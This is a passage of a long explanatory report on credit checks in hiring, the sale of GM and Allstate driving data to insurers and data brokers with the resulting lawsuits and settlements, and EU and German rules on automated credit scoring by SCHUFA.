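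Ballance and colleagues reached a similar result with different data, combining a 5 percent sample of Equifax files with government counts of jobs by census tract, a neighborhood-sized area. In tracts with an average credit score below 620, about a tenth of the total, employment grew roughly 4 to 7.5 percent more after a ban than in comparable tracts elsewhere. Most of the gains were in jobs paying over $15,000 a year, especially in government and transportation. Employment did not change in finance, which the bans largely exempted.

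Poor neighborhoods in those states might have been recovering anyway, so Ballance and colleagues looked at places near state borders, where residents could work in either state. Even with the number of employed residents held constant, people in low-score tracts became more likely to commute into a state with a ban, which a local recovery would not explain.

But employment fell in tracts with average scores of 630 to 650, just above the lowest group, and total employment did not change. The manuscript's abstract said that bans "increased" employment in the lowest-scoring tracts. The published version says that they "shifted" employment to those tracts, which is a better description.

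### What employers used instead

Employers who lose one piece of information can look for another, which economists call signal substitution. Ballance and colleagues found it in 74 million online job advertisements. In low-credit-score cities covered by a ban, the share of advertisements asking for a college degree rose by about 5 percentage points, or 22 percent, and the average experience requested rose by three months, or 26 percent.

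In an invented example, 200 people apply to a trucking company, half of them white and half Black. Before a ban on credit checks, the company interviews everyone with clean credit. Afterward, it interviews everyone with a degree or three years' experience. The numbers follow a pattern Ballance and colleagues found, in which neighborhoods with more Black residents have fewer college graduates for each person with fair credit.

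| Applicants | Number | Interviews with credit checks | Interviews after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, clean credit | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| White, bad credit | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Black, clean credit | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Black, bad credit | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 120 |

The company interviews 120 people either way. Of the 80 applicants with bad credit, 35 now get an interview, and 35 people with clean credit lose theirs. The number of Black applicants interviewed falls from 50 to 40, even though Black applicants were more likely than white applicants to have bad credit. Ana, whose credit report wrongly lists a late payment, benefits only if she has the degree or the experience.

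### Black applicants

*Deleting a Signal* (Bartik and Nelson, 2025) found that state bans on employer credit checks lowered the job-finding rate of Black job seekers by 3 percentage points. Black workers hired after a ban were 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily. According to an abstract of an earlier draft, included in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, the data came from state unemployment insurance records and the government's monthly Current Population Survey, which interviews the same households repeatedly. Ballance and colleagues, using a different census survey, estimated that unemployment among Black workers rose by about one percentage point relative to white workers. They also found a fall about half as large in employment among people under 22, but it was not significant after they accounted for existing trends.

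Bartik and Nelson argue that removing a signal hurts the group for whom the remaining signals are least reliable. They estimate that other screening tools, such as interviews, contain about 60 percent more noise for Black applicants than for white ones. Their explanation does not require Black applicants to have fewer degrees.

The usual model of hiring, which Ballance and colleagues also set out, shows how this works. An employer who knows that interviews are unreliable discounts them, and moves each applicant's estimated ability toward the average:

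estimate = average + w × (signal − average), where w = s² / (s² + n²)

The term s is how much true ability varies between people, and n is how much the signal errs. Suppose average ability is the same for both groups and s is 10. Interviews have an n of 10 for white applicants and 16 for Black applicants, so w, the weight on the interview, is 0.50 for white applicants and 0.28 for Black applicants. If one applicant from each group interviews at 20 points above average, the employer estimates the white applicant's ability at 10 points above average and the Black applicant's at 5.6. If the job requires 8 points above average, only the white applicant gets it.

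Suppose the employer also sees credit reports, which err by 10 for both groups and put both applicants 20 points above average. Combining the report with the interview raises the estimates to 13.3 and 11.6, and both applicants get the job. Under a ban on credit reports, the Black applicant would not get the job despite having good credit. Less accurate screening would also lead employers to hire more people who are bad matches, which could explain the extra job losses.

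The model assumes that employers illegally treat applicants differently by race. The report helps in this example only because I made it equally accurate for both groups. If credit reports did not help employers predict job performance, removing them should not hurt anyone, so Bartik and Nelson's result is in some tension with the studies that found little connection between credit and performance. Employers may still rely on a weak signal, and applicants with clean files may benefit even if that reliance is unjustified.

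### Fewer job openings

Cortés, Glover and Tasci measured employers' demand for workers using online job advertisements by county and occupation from 2005 to 2016. In each county with a ban, they compared openings in occupations that the ban covered with openings in exempt ones, allowing for national trends in each occupation. In an early draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans* (2017), they estimated that vacancies fell by 9.5 to 12.4 percent. In the published version (2022), they estimated a fall of 5.5 percent.

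Job advertisements fell more in counties with many low-score residents, in jobs that rarely require college and in routine work. The authors take this as a sign that employers valued credit reports most when they had little other information about applicants. Along state borders, the fall came entirely from covered occupations, with no significant change in exempt ones. A slight rise in unemployment was not statistically significant. The number of jobs may have fallen less than the number of advertisements, since the study also found more hiring of people who already had a job elsewhere.

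### Whether the studies conflict

Most of the disagreement comes from the studies measuring different groups of people. In the trucking example, three researchers could report different results and all be right. One who surveyed only people with bad credit would report a large gain, one who surveyed Black applicants would report a loss, and one who counted everybody would find no change.

Friedberg and colleagues estimated that the bans raised the job-finding rate for all job seekers by about 9 percent, a statistically insignificant increase, while Bartik and Nelson's estimate was close to zero. Part of the gap comes from the surveys. Bartik and Nelson used the Current Population Survey, which asks about work once a month, so it misses short spells of unemployment, and does not follow people who move. When Friedberg and colleagues imposed the same limits on their own data, their estimate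 fell to under 3 percent, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

The 28 percent figure is also compatible with no change in total employment. If 1.8 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 17 percent of unemployed people find one, about 90.4 percent of the labor force has a job. Raising the job-finding rate by 28 percent lifts that share to 92.4 percent, a gain of two percentage points. Since only 18 percent of the labor force is distressed, total employment would rise by less than 0.4 points, and small losses among everyone else would cancel that gain.

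The results on race are harder to settle. Friedberg and colleagues found no harm to Black job seekers, but their survey included few of them in states with bans, and the estimates changed when they dropped particular states. Their data can't confirm or rule out Bartik and Nelson's finding, which rests on better data for this question and fits what Ballance and colleagues found.

The one real conflict in the evidence comes from *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020), which linked bankruptcy filings to Social Security earnings records. Jobs and earnings did not improve when a bankruptcy disappeared from a person's file after seven or ten years. That might be because employers care more about recent unpaid bills, and because the person's score rose by only about 10 points. But the paper also found no gain in employment among people who had filed for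 bankruptcy in the first four states with bans. Friedberg and colleagues repeated this test and got the same result. They suggest that yearly records are too coarse to show a job found a few weeks sooner. That is plausible, but it also implies that the bans did little for the group's employment over a whole year.

A ban may also weaken the incentive to repay. Corbae and Glover found that after a ban, people with scores well above average became about 1.1 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a debt, compared with people with average scores. Their model of the economy predicts that lenders would respond by raising interest rates, which would hurt borrowers generally. It also predicts 13 fewer days of unemployment for less productive workers and two more days for highly productive ones. Corbae and Glover calibrated the model to match the 28 percent figure, so its agreement with that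 figure is not independent confirmation.

The evidence suggests that banning the use of a record in hiring can move jobs toward people whom a bad record had kept out, even when the ban exempts many employers and most checks continue. It does not appear to create jobs. The people harmed seem to be mainly those who look similar on paper to the intended beneficiaries, such as applicants with mediocre credit or no degree, and Black applicants whose clean files had been helping them. The effects depend heavily on what employers use instead, and many have gained software that ranks applicants since these studies.

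The stage of hiring at which a limit applies also matters. "Ban-the-box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on the first application form but usually let them check later. Friedberg and colleagues cite studies in which these laws did not raise employment among people with records, while callbacks for Black applicants fell. The credit bans, by contrast, kept the report out of the whole hiring process. Most of them began when unemployment was high, so their effects in a tighter labor market are still unknown. New York may provide some evidence, because its law requires the state to report to the legislature within two years and include feedback from employers, according to Law and the Workplace's *New York State to Restrict Use of Consumer Credit Information in Hiring* (2025).

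## Driving scores sold to car insurers

Modern cars can record in detail how their owners drive, information that credit files don't contain. For years General Motors (GM) sold its customers' driving records to LexisNexis Risk Solutions, the agency that also sells court judgments to lenders, and to Verisk, a data company that serves insurers. Both firms turned the records into driving scores for car insurers. GM stopped selling the records in March 2024, within two weeks of a newspaper report, and regulators and courts have since tried several ways to limit the trade.

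### From the sensors to the insurance quote

GM first shared driving data with insurers openly. From 2005 it worked with them on plans in which customers installed a monitoring device and earned a discount for driving well, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *State of Nebraska ex rel. Michael T. Hilgers v. General Motors LLC* (2025), a complaint accusing GM of deceiving its customers. By 2015 GM was building the equipment into almost all its new cars, so drivers no longer had to install it.

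The fullest account of what followed is *In re Consumer Vehicle Driving Data Tracking Collection* (2026), an April opinion by the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia in the drivers' combined lawsuits. At that stage the judge had to treat the drivers' allegations as true, and no trial has tested them.

More than 200 sensors in a GM car feed small computers that track speed, braking, seat belts and much else. A control unit sends data to GM over a mobile phone network, some during the drive and some afterward. In 2016 GM launched Smart Driver, a feature of its OnStar emergency and navigation service that gave people game-style feedback on their driving. GM also sold the same data.

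| Step | What happened | What the driver could see |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Sensors recorded each trip and sent the data to GM | Nothing |
| Smart Driver | GM counted hard braking, hard acceleration, late-night driving, trips without a seat belt and speeds over 80 miles per hour | A monthly report and a score, with tips |
| Sale | GM sent the records to Verisk and LexisNexis with names, home addresses and vehicle numbers | A privacy policy in which GM stated that it did not sell driving data |
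| Score | Each company computed a driving score and stored it in a database | Her own file, if she knew to ask for it |
| Quote | Insurers paid for access and used the data to set prices or refuse cover | A higher price |

The FTC says GM recorded the location of some customers' cars as often as every three seconds. Nebraska's complaint lists 36 kinds of data, including fuel use, seat belt status, latitude and longitude. It says the data came from more than 14 million vehicles and that insurers could look up the scores of more than 16 million drivers. The risk factors, which GM developed itself, also included sharp turns.

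The contracts encouraged GM, Verisk and LexisNexis to expand the trade in driving data. Verisk paid GM royalties on the access it sold to insurers, and had to seek out other carmakers with similar data. LexisNexis paid several million dollars in 2019 for two years of past records, then guaranteed GM a minimum annual payment if enough new GM cars supplied data. GM earned extra if certain other carmakers signed up. By 2022, five of the ten largest insurers had access to the LexisNexis database.

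GM reportedly made about $20 million from the two companies, or roughly $1.40 for each of 14 million vehicles. Chad Weaver, who owned a 2023 Corvette, alleges that in December 2023 his insurer, USAA, obtained his LexisNexis report and raised his premium by about $50 a month, or $600 a year. He had no accidents, claims or tickets that would explain the increase.

### What customers had agreed to

According to Nebraska, GM told the data companies that its customers had consented. Dealers enrolled buyers in OnStar when they collected their cars. Buyers saw a screen that presented enrollment as a step to complete before taking ownership, though it was optional. The user terms ran to 29 pages and the privacy statement to 18. Anyone who declined got a warning that features such as automatic crash response would stop working. GM rewarded dealers who enrolled buyers and penalized those who didn't,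 and some dealers clicked through the screens without asking.

Nebraska alleges that even a buyer who read every page would not have learned that GM planned to sell the data. One customer told GM that he or she had signed up so that OnStar could track the car, and added, "now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

### The 640 trips

The New York Times reported the practice on March 11, 2024. One of its sources, a Chevrolet Bolt driver, had asked for his LexisNexis file. According to MediaPost's *Automakers Share Driving Data With Insurance Companies*, he received more than 130 pages covering 640 trips that he or his wife had made in six months. The file listed each trip's start and end times, distance, and any speeding, hard braking or sharp acceleration, but not where they had gone. Kia, Subaru and Mitsubishi also contributed to the LexisNexis database.

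Eleven days later the newspaper reported that GM had stopped sending data to both companies (DeMattia, 2024, *General Motors Stops Selling Drive Data to Insurance Data Providers*). GM later closed Smart Driver too. No regulator had ordered it to, and the federal order came 22 months later. GM may have given up the income so quickly because it was small for a company that sold 2.7 million vehicles in the United States in 2024.

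The Fair Credit Reporting Act required LexisNexis to show drivers the files it held on them, and those files exposed the sale of driving data that GM's consent screens had hidden for years. GM had a reason to keep the screens vague, and it asked for consent before there was any data to look at. The files listed particular trips, so drivers could compare the trip dates with the date of an increase in their insurance price.

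But the access right helped mostly because a reporter publicized the results. Drivers have to know which agency to ask, and few had heard of LexisNexis or Verisk. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's *General Motors to Pay $12.75M to Settle California Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2026) lists where drivers can request both files. An adverse action notice would also name the agency, but Weaver alleges that USAA gave no explanation for his increase.

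The Bolt driver also could not have used his rights under the Act to stop the sales. He could dispute only inaccurate records, such as a trip that never happened, and he could see the file only because GM had sold the data to a consumer reporting agency. In November 2020 GM relaunched its own insurance business, OnStar Insurance, which used OnStar data for its quotes and was selling in 38 states within ten months. Because OnStar Insurance used the GM group's own records, it owed drivers much less under the Act.

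### The federal order and the California judgment

In January 2025 the FTC announced a complaint against GM and a proposed settlement. The complaint alleged that GM had misled people into enrolling and had sold their data without consent. The FTC finalized the order by a 2–0 vote in January 2026, after a change of administration. The order bars GM from giving location or driving data to any consumer reporting agency for five years. For 20 years GM must get people's express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. It must also let customers see and delete their data and opt out of most collection.

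GM paid no fine, but each violation of the order could cost it up to $51,744. The FTC calls the five-year ban "fencing-in relief," a restriction broader than the alleged conduct, meant to keep a company from repeating it. The order binds only GM, so Kia, Subaru and Mitsubishi can still supply driving data to the same agencies.

In a settlement announced in May 2026, GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million, the largest penalty so far under the state's privacy law, without admitting liability. The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) alleges that from 2020 to 2024 GM sold the names, locations and driving records of hundreds of thousands of Californians. If GM sold the data of 500,000 people, the penalty is about $25 per person, many times what GM earned per car from the data.

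California's case against GM rested partly on a rule that is still unusual in the United States. Since 2023, the state's privacy law has allowed companies to collect, keep and use personal information only for the purpose they gathered it for or a compatible one. GM kept driving data long after OnStar needed it and then sold it for insurance pricing. The rule holds the seller responsible for the new purpose, while Rona-Tas's concept of off-label use concerns what the buyer of a rating does with it. This was the state's first case under the rule.

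The Napa County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) bars GM from selling driving data to reporting agencies for five years "absent consent," an exception missing from the Attorney General's announcement. The federal ban has no such exception, so for now it gives Californians more protection from these sales. The judgment is stricter than the federal ban about how GM gets consent, requiring it to ask separately for each unrelated service that uses the data.

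GM must also delete most of the old data within 180 days unless the customer agrees to let GM keep it. GM has to ask LexisNexis and Verisk to delete the records it sold them, and can't send either company more data until that company confirms it received the request. The judgment does not require the two companies to comply. In April the federal judge noted that they still held the records and could pass them to insurers.

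### What drivers can still claim against LexisNexis and Verisk

The federal opinion covers 47 named drivers and 65 claims. Only LexisNexis and Verisk face the claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which alleges that they breached the Act's accuracy duty. For that claim to proceed, the drivers had to allege inaccurate reports, unreasonable procedures and a resulting loss. They argued that the reports were inaccurate in three ways.

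| Alleged inaccuracy | Named drivers who allege it | Claim for negligence | Claim for a willful violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entries, such as wrong trip times, a nonexistent lien or someone else's Social Security number | 9 | Survives | Survives |
| Other people's driving, reported under the owner's name | 28 | Survives | Survives |
| Events without context, such as braking hard to avoid a crash | All | Survives | Fails |

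The companies answered the second argument by saying that insurers price the car, not the person. On that view, if Ana lends her car to a friend who brakes hard and drives home after midnight, the record is still right because it shows how people drive that car. But the reports carried the owners' names and addresses, and the judge reasoned that the information would follow the owners even after they changed cars or households.

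The companies argued that they did not have to explain why a driver braked, citing a case in which a credit bureau did not have to explain why someone paid late. The judge thought the comparison was weak because a payment is either overdue or not, while each company chose its own definition of bad driving. A driver could be marked for high speed on a road where 80 miles per hour is legal. The companies need not ask drivers for their side of the story, but the judge held that they must take steps to make sure insurers understand what the entries mean.

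There was also reason to doubt their procedures, because one LexisNexis report showed a negative number of driving events. The judge required drivers only to make it plausible that the report was a substantial factor in a higher premium, not to rule out every other cause, and Weaver's account was enough. Nine drivers who did not allege any price increase or other harm lost their claims under the Act.

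Drivers can't use the context argument to claim a willful violation, because the law on driving data was unsettled, as the law on notices had been in *Safeco*. Drivers with no other argument therefore have to prove what the report cost them and can't collect the $100 to $1,000 that the Act allows for willful violations.

The judge did not consider whether the reports had a permissible purpose, because the drivers had not properly included that claim in their complaint. The claim would have been hard to win, since insurance underwriting is a permissible purpose whether or not the data is about credit. The Act's limits on purpose therefore did little to stop driving records from moving into insurance, and the case against the two agencies under the Act is about whether their reports were accurate.

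Other claims cover the sales themselves. GM and the agencies argued that the federal Act overrides the state-law claims, but the judge held that it overrides only those about inaccurate reporting, so claims about missing notice and consent can continue. Claims under the federal wiretap law can also continue. The judge dismissed 14 state consumer protection claims against the agencies. Twelve failed because the drivers' lawyers did not defend them, and two failed because the state laws required a closer relationship with consumers than the agencies had, since their customers were insurers rather than drivers.

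### Allstate's phone software

GM collected driving data through its own cars, while Texas alleges that the insurer Allstate collected it through other companies' phone apps. In January 2025 the state sued Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity. WilmerHale's *Texas AG Brings First Ever Lawsuit Under a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) describes the suit as the first under a law of that kind. Texas also accuses the companies of violating its data broker and insurance laws, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

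Allstate allegedly paid app developers millions of dollars to include Arity's software in apps such as Life360, which families use to see where their members are. These apps already asked for a phone's location, so users had no reason to be suspicious. The software recorded position and speed every 15 seconds or less, and Arity built a database on more than 45 million Americans. Texas claims in a lawsuit that Allstate used the database to justify higher premiums and sold access to other insurers. The suit also alleges that Allstate bought data on drivers of Toyota, Mazda, Jeep and other makes, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate Faces Data Collection Lawsuit from Texas Attorney General*. Allstate denies the allegations.

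If the allegations are right, identifying the driver is harder than in GM's case. A car's sensors at least record how someone drove that car. A phone can move at 70 miles per hour while its owner is in the passenger seat, so the software would have to guess whether the owner was driving.

So far the courts have considered only whether Texas can sue the companies in its own courts. A trial judge dismissed the case in April 2025 because neither company has its headquarters or legal home in the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Ends Texas Data Collection Claims in Latest Paxton Blow* (2025). Texas appealed, and the appeals judges seemed divided at a hearing in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026). A state privacy law can't do much against an out-of-state company if the state's courts can't hear the case.

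### Why Californians' premiums did not rise

GM sold Californians' data too, but the state's investigators concluded that the sales did not raise drivers' premiums, likely because California bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. The same voter-approved system also bars the use of credit history. In Michigan, by contrast, insurers may use third-party data in their pricing models, the state's regulator told Michigan Public (*General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years*, 2026).

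California limited both collection and use, which allows a rough comparison of the two. Its privacy law required notice of the sales and, from 2023, restricted new uses of old data. GM allegedly ignored these rules until the press reported on the sales. The limit on insurers worked throughout, even though drivers didn't know about the sales, because it didn't depend on drivers reading the terms or on GM obeying the law.

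The difference in enforcement probably explains much of this. California insurers need approval before they change their rates, so the regulator can check for forbidden factors first. GM's contracts with the data companies were private, and state investigators had to discover them afterward.

The comparison has weaknesses. The Attorney General's office says only that the insurance law was the "likely" reason, and it has not published a study of premiums. The evidence of increases elsewhere comes mainly from press reports and drivers' lawsuits. Still, the explanation is strong, because an insurer has little use for a score that it can't factor into its prices.

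A ban on insurers using driving data also does not stop other companies from buying it, including location records that can reveal visits to a hospital or a place of worship. Attorney General Rob Bonta said it was unclear whether anyone had used GM's location data to estimate how much people would pay for goods, Times of San Diego (2026) reported. If a Californian moved to Michigan, an insurer there might also be free to use records of her old trips. Limits on collecting the data would address both problems if companies followed them.

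### The case for scoring driving

Insurers have a better argument for using driving data than for using credit history. Nobody has convincingly explained why a missed card payment predicts a claim, but the connection between hard braking and accidents is easy to understand. Careful driving also fits the ordinary ideas of good conduct that mattered to the lawmakers Kiviat studied, and people can change how they drive. If Ana's insurer priced her on her driving instead of her credit, the stranger's late payment in her file would not raise her premium.

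Those advantages depend on the insurer using driving data instead of credit history, not alongside it, and on the measures being fair. A nurse who works night shifts is marked down for late-night driving however carefully she drives. None of these cases has tested how well the scores predict claims.

Drivers can still share their data for a discount under the settlements. GM can give driving data to insurers if the customer agrees, although it is under a five-year federal ban on supplying reporting agencies. Drivers can also use an insurer's own app or device. Several carmakers have features for sharing data with insurers. EFF points to Toyota's "Insure Connect" and Kia's less obviously named "Driving Score," and advises people who don't want to share to look for such settings and turn them off.

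A voluntary discount can raise prices for people who refuse it. Suppose an insurer has 100 customers. Fifty are careful drivers who cost it $800 a year each, and the other 50 cost it $1,200 each. It charges everyone $1,000, then offers $800 to anyone whose driving data shows low risk. If 49 of the careful drivers accept and Ana, the fiftieth, refuses because she values her privacy, the remaining 51 customers cost an average of $1,192. To break even, the insurer has to charge each of them that much, so Ana pays nearly $400 more than people who drive just as well.

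Ana has not given consent and the insurer has collected nothing about her, so it has broken no consent rule. A regulator could reduce the pressure on her to share by capping the discount, but careful drivers who share would save less.

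## SCHUFA and the European right against automated decisions

California's case against GM rested partly on a rule limiting new uses of old data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, imposes a similar rule, called purpose limitation, on every industry. It also gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Courts have worked out how this right applies to scores mainly in disputes over SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau.

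### What SCHUFA holds and who uses it

SCHUFA is a private company with data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organizations (vzbv). Logan's *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026* reports that more than 10,000 companies supply the data, including banks, phone companies, insurers and utilities.

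SCHUFA has long sold separate scores for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, phone companies, retailers and online shops. Most of these uses resemble lending, because German shops often send goods before the customer pays, and phone companies bill by the month. Renting is less like lending, but Logan lists it with loans and bank accounts as requiring a current SCHUFA report. Tenants usually get the report themselves and give it to the landlord.

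### Purpose limitation in practice

Under the GDPR, companies must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with them. The company names these purposes, whereas the American Fair Credit Reporting Act lists the permitted purposes in the statute. A regulator or court may later judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the original ones. Each use also needs a legal basis. Credit bureaus often rely on "legitimate interests," which allow a company to process data unless the person's own interests outweigh them.

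That test can favor sharing data. In October 2025 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, ruled on a phone company that told SCHUFA when customers signed a contract, whether or not they ever paid late. According to the BGH's *Zulässigkeit der Übermittlung der Positivdaten durch einen Mobilfunkdiensteanbieter an die SCHUFA* (2025), the request to stop these transfers was too broad because it also covered lawful transfers made to prevent fraud. The law firm Loschelder (2025) explains that the court saw no less intrusive method that would work equally well, and did not consider the existence of a phone contract sensitive information.

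Regulators have been stricter with online shops. Some shops ran credit bureau checks on customers before they had chosen how to pay, then hid the invoice and installment options from those with poor results. The customers did not know that anyone had assessed them. In November 2026 Germany's data protection authorities declared this generally unlawful, as the blog post *Die Prüfung kam vor der Frage* (2026) describes. A shop may run the check only after the customer picks a payment method that carries a risk of default, which paying in advance does not.

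### The right in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by national or EU law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved."

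Article 22 of the GDPR does not restrict who may buy a score or for what purpose. A landlord, a phone company and a bank can all use the same score, as long as a person really makes each decision. The protection depends on what counts as a decision and whether a person made it.

### A refused loan

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the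 European Union (CJEU).

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU considered three conditions for the right against automated decisions to apply. First, there must be a decision, a term the court found broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must be solely automated, which nobody disputed for SCHUFA's calculation. Third, it must significantly affect the person. On this point, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a score is too low.

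The court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could be left without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to give her one, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have to explain but be unable to, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which somebody else "draws strongly" to begin, carry out or end a contract. The GDPR prohibits such a score unless an exception applies. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. Whether the same score is a prohibited decision can therefore depend on how heavily the company buying it relies on it.

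A German rule on scoring might have provided an exception to the right against automated decisions, but it regulated the use of scores, not their creation, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was valid. Without an exception, SCHUFA would have broken the law each time it produced a decisive score.

### Old insolvencies

On the same day the court decided a second SCHUFA dispute, which the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) summarizes. German insolvency law can release people from their remaining debts so that they can start again. The public register deletes the record of the release after six months, but the credit bureaus' code of conduct let the bureaus keep it for three years and count it against people. The court ruled that private bureaus may not keep the record longer than the public register does. The legislature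 had already decided that after six months a person's interest in a new start outweighs the public's interest in knowing.

American bureaus can report a bankruptcy for ten years. The German limit also removes the entry from every later score, whoever buys it, and the person doesn't have to show that any score was decisive. But it covers only records that also appear in a public register. For ordinary late payments, German bureaus still follow their own code. Since January 2025, the code has allowed them to cut storage from 36 months to 18 for a single default that the person settles within 100 days, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*.

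### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court ruled that the bureau had not given her meaningful information about the logic behind the check, or a sufficient reason for withholding it. When she tried to enforce that judgment, the next court did not know exactly what the bureau had to disclose, so it asked the CJEU.

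The CJEU ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (February 2025) that the bureau must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested telling people how much different data would have changed the result.

Ana's case shows why that suggestion is useful. The logistic regression formula behind her score would not help her much. If the bureau told her she would score 669 instead of 649 without the late payment, she could go straight to the stranger's debt in her file.

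A bureau that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show that part to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the bureau's interests against those of the person scored. National law may not exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. After this ruling, SCHUFA could no longer decide for itself what to withhold from people like OQ.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, doubts that technical explanations achieve much on their own. They can formally comply with the law without telling people anything they can act on, so Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions in legal terms as well. Ana might learn that a late payment lowered her score by 20 points and still not know whether the lender was entitled to count it. Górski also notes that the EU's new consumer credit directive requires lenders to explain automated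 credit assessments, and that the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant one.

### SCHUFA's published score

On March 17, 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score that people can check for themselves. It runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria chosen from 250, according to BIIA. Expatica reports that a record without payment defaults earns up to 264 points. Other criteria include the age of a person's oldest bank account and credit card, recent applications for financial products, and time at the current address. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score and says people and companies now see the same number for the first time.

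SCHUFA's undated page *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25 percent of firms have switched from its old industry scores to the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers to have switched by the end of 2026. Until the rest switch, a person can study the new, published score while their bank uses a different one to make its decision.

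Once people could see the criteria, they began to dispute them. A man with more than €300,000 in cash and no debts scored 695 and told a consumer advice center that he felt harmed. Others had lost points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank account, and some now felt pressure to plan such decisions around the score. A 22-year-old objected that his short credit history simply reflected his age. Advisers picked out these striking cases, and vzbv cautions that they do not show how common such problems are. They suggest that an open formula can still seem unfair, and that the age of a person's oldest account is a proxy for the person's own age.

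### Germany's new scoring law

The government's first attempt to replace the old scoring rule lapsed when the governing coalition collapsed in 2024. The Bundestag, the German parliament, passed a new version in April 2026 as part of a consumer credit law, and it took effect on November 20. The text is in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026). Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act authorizes automated scoring under certain conditions, which provides the missing exception to Article 22.

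| Information | Old scoring rule | Section 37a |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Allowed with notice, if it was not the only data | Banned |
| Age, sex, name, social network data | No specific ban | Banned |
| Payments into and out of bank accounts | No specific ban | Banned |
| Unpaid debts | Only under conditions, such as a court judgment or two written reminders and no objection | Same |
| The finished score | No specific limit on reuse | Only for the purpose it was made for |

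The last row comes closer than anything in American law to a general ban on off-label use. A company that holds a score for Ana's loan may not use that score to decide something else. But the committee's explanation applies this limit only to the score itself. A company may still use the underlying records for other purposes under the GDPR's general rules, and it can calculate a second score from them if it can show that they predict the new behavior. American car insurers did much the same when they put new weights on old credit files. The old rule also required companies to show relevance, and landlords were already asking for SCHUFA reports while it was in force.

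A bureau must also tell people, on request, which data it used, how it weighted the most influential criteria, what the score means and who received it. People can contest a decision and have a human decide instead. The committee expected about 20,000 challenges a year across roughly a dozen companies, and allowed only 15 minutes of staff time for each.

Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, argued that the absolute ban on address and account data endangered established fraud checks and harmed consumers. The committee answered that matching addresses to catch fraud in online shopping falls outside the section. The credit bureau CRIF's lobbying entry on the 2024 draft, *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), calls parts of the draft contrary to EU law.

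The far-right AfD party opposed the law for a different reason. It predicted that people who want better terms will consent to the use of the banned data, since the consent exception in Article 22 still applies. Drivers who share their data for an insurance discount face the same pressure to consent. On a smaller point, the law bans "address data" without saying whether that includes how long someone has lived at an address, which is one of the twelve criteria in SCHUFA's score.

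The most important limit on § 37a BDSG comes from the German data protection authorities. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), their resolution, states that the section applies directly only to automated decisions. The GDPR lets member states write exceptions to Article 22, but not add conditions for data processing in general. Where a score is only one factor, the authorities want companies to weigh the same concerns when they balance interests, which is a much weaker limit than a ban. A motion in Bavaria's state parliament, the Bayerischer Landtag's *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz*, already asks for an early evaluation of the section.

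### Adding a human reviewer

Companies therefore have a reason to make their decisions look less automated. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* says that the word "solely" in Article 22 has long been a concern. If it were enough for an employee to sign off on whatever the computer recommends, any company could easily avoid the rule.

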